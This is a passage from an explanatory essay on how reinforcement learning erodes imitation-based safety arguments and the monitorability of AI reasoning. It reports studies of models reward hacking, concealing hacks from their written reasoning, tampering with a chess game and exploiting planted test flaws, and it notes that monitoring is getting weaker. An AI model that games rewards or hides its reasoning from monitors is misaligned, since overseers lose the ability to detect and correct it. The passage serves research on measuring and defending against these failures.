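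Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can backfire. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run that trained on the written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Reasoning that appears honest is another training target that a model can meet without being honest. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a more promising method, which trains the reasoning to stay informative about the output without using a monitor's verdicts or examples of particular bad behaviour. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it.

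### Less cheating and weaker oversight

Some measured misbehaviour fell during 2026. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If Gui is right that models learn to cheat in environments that leak answers, developers can reduce cheating by fixing those environments. In Byrnes's example, too, a developer who noticed the problem could deduct points for eating ghosts.

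Such measurements are most convincing when they do not depend on what a model writes about itself. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known flaws in 89 programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent exploits one, and includes records of 2,225 attempts. Even if a model never cheated in that many independent attempts, its true rate of cheating could be as high as about 1 in 740, at 95 per cent confidence. The test also covers only the flaws its designers thought to plant.

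For everything else, developers rely on monitoring, which is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Some have weakened faster than the institute expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

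Both trends can be real, but together they make progress harder to judge. If misbehaviour fell from 10 to 5 per cent of tasks while the share of it that monitors caught fell from 90 to 60 per cent, the recorded rate would drop from 9 to 3 per cent. That is a fall of two-thirds, although actual misbehaviour would only have halved.

### What survives of the guarantee

Once RL has changed a model's behaviour, the central argument for exact imitation no longer applies, because nobody can establish what the model will do from what its human teachers would have done. Training that rewards only outcomes also removes the formal limit on how far the model's reasoning can drift from human language.

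Reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning less readable, though careful training can restore some of the readability and better imitation can also reduce it. Reinforcement learning also weakens human habits that reduce reward, as the coding agents' search for leaked answers suggests. The underlying concepts probably survive much better. A model that tampers with a chess game can still explain what a fair game is, and developers can use that knowledge when they train it to behave differently.

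No one has yet measured how well RL preserves habits that don't affect reward. To find out, a developer could train an imitator on the work of programmers who never cheat, test its honesty in many unrelated situations, and repeat the tests after increasing amounts of RL with both sound and flawed rewards. None of the studies described here began with such a carefully chosen group of people. Byrnes's prediction is persuasive for a kindness that lowers the score by 3,000 points, but there are no comparable figures for kindnesses that don't affect the score.
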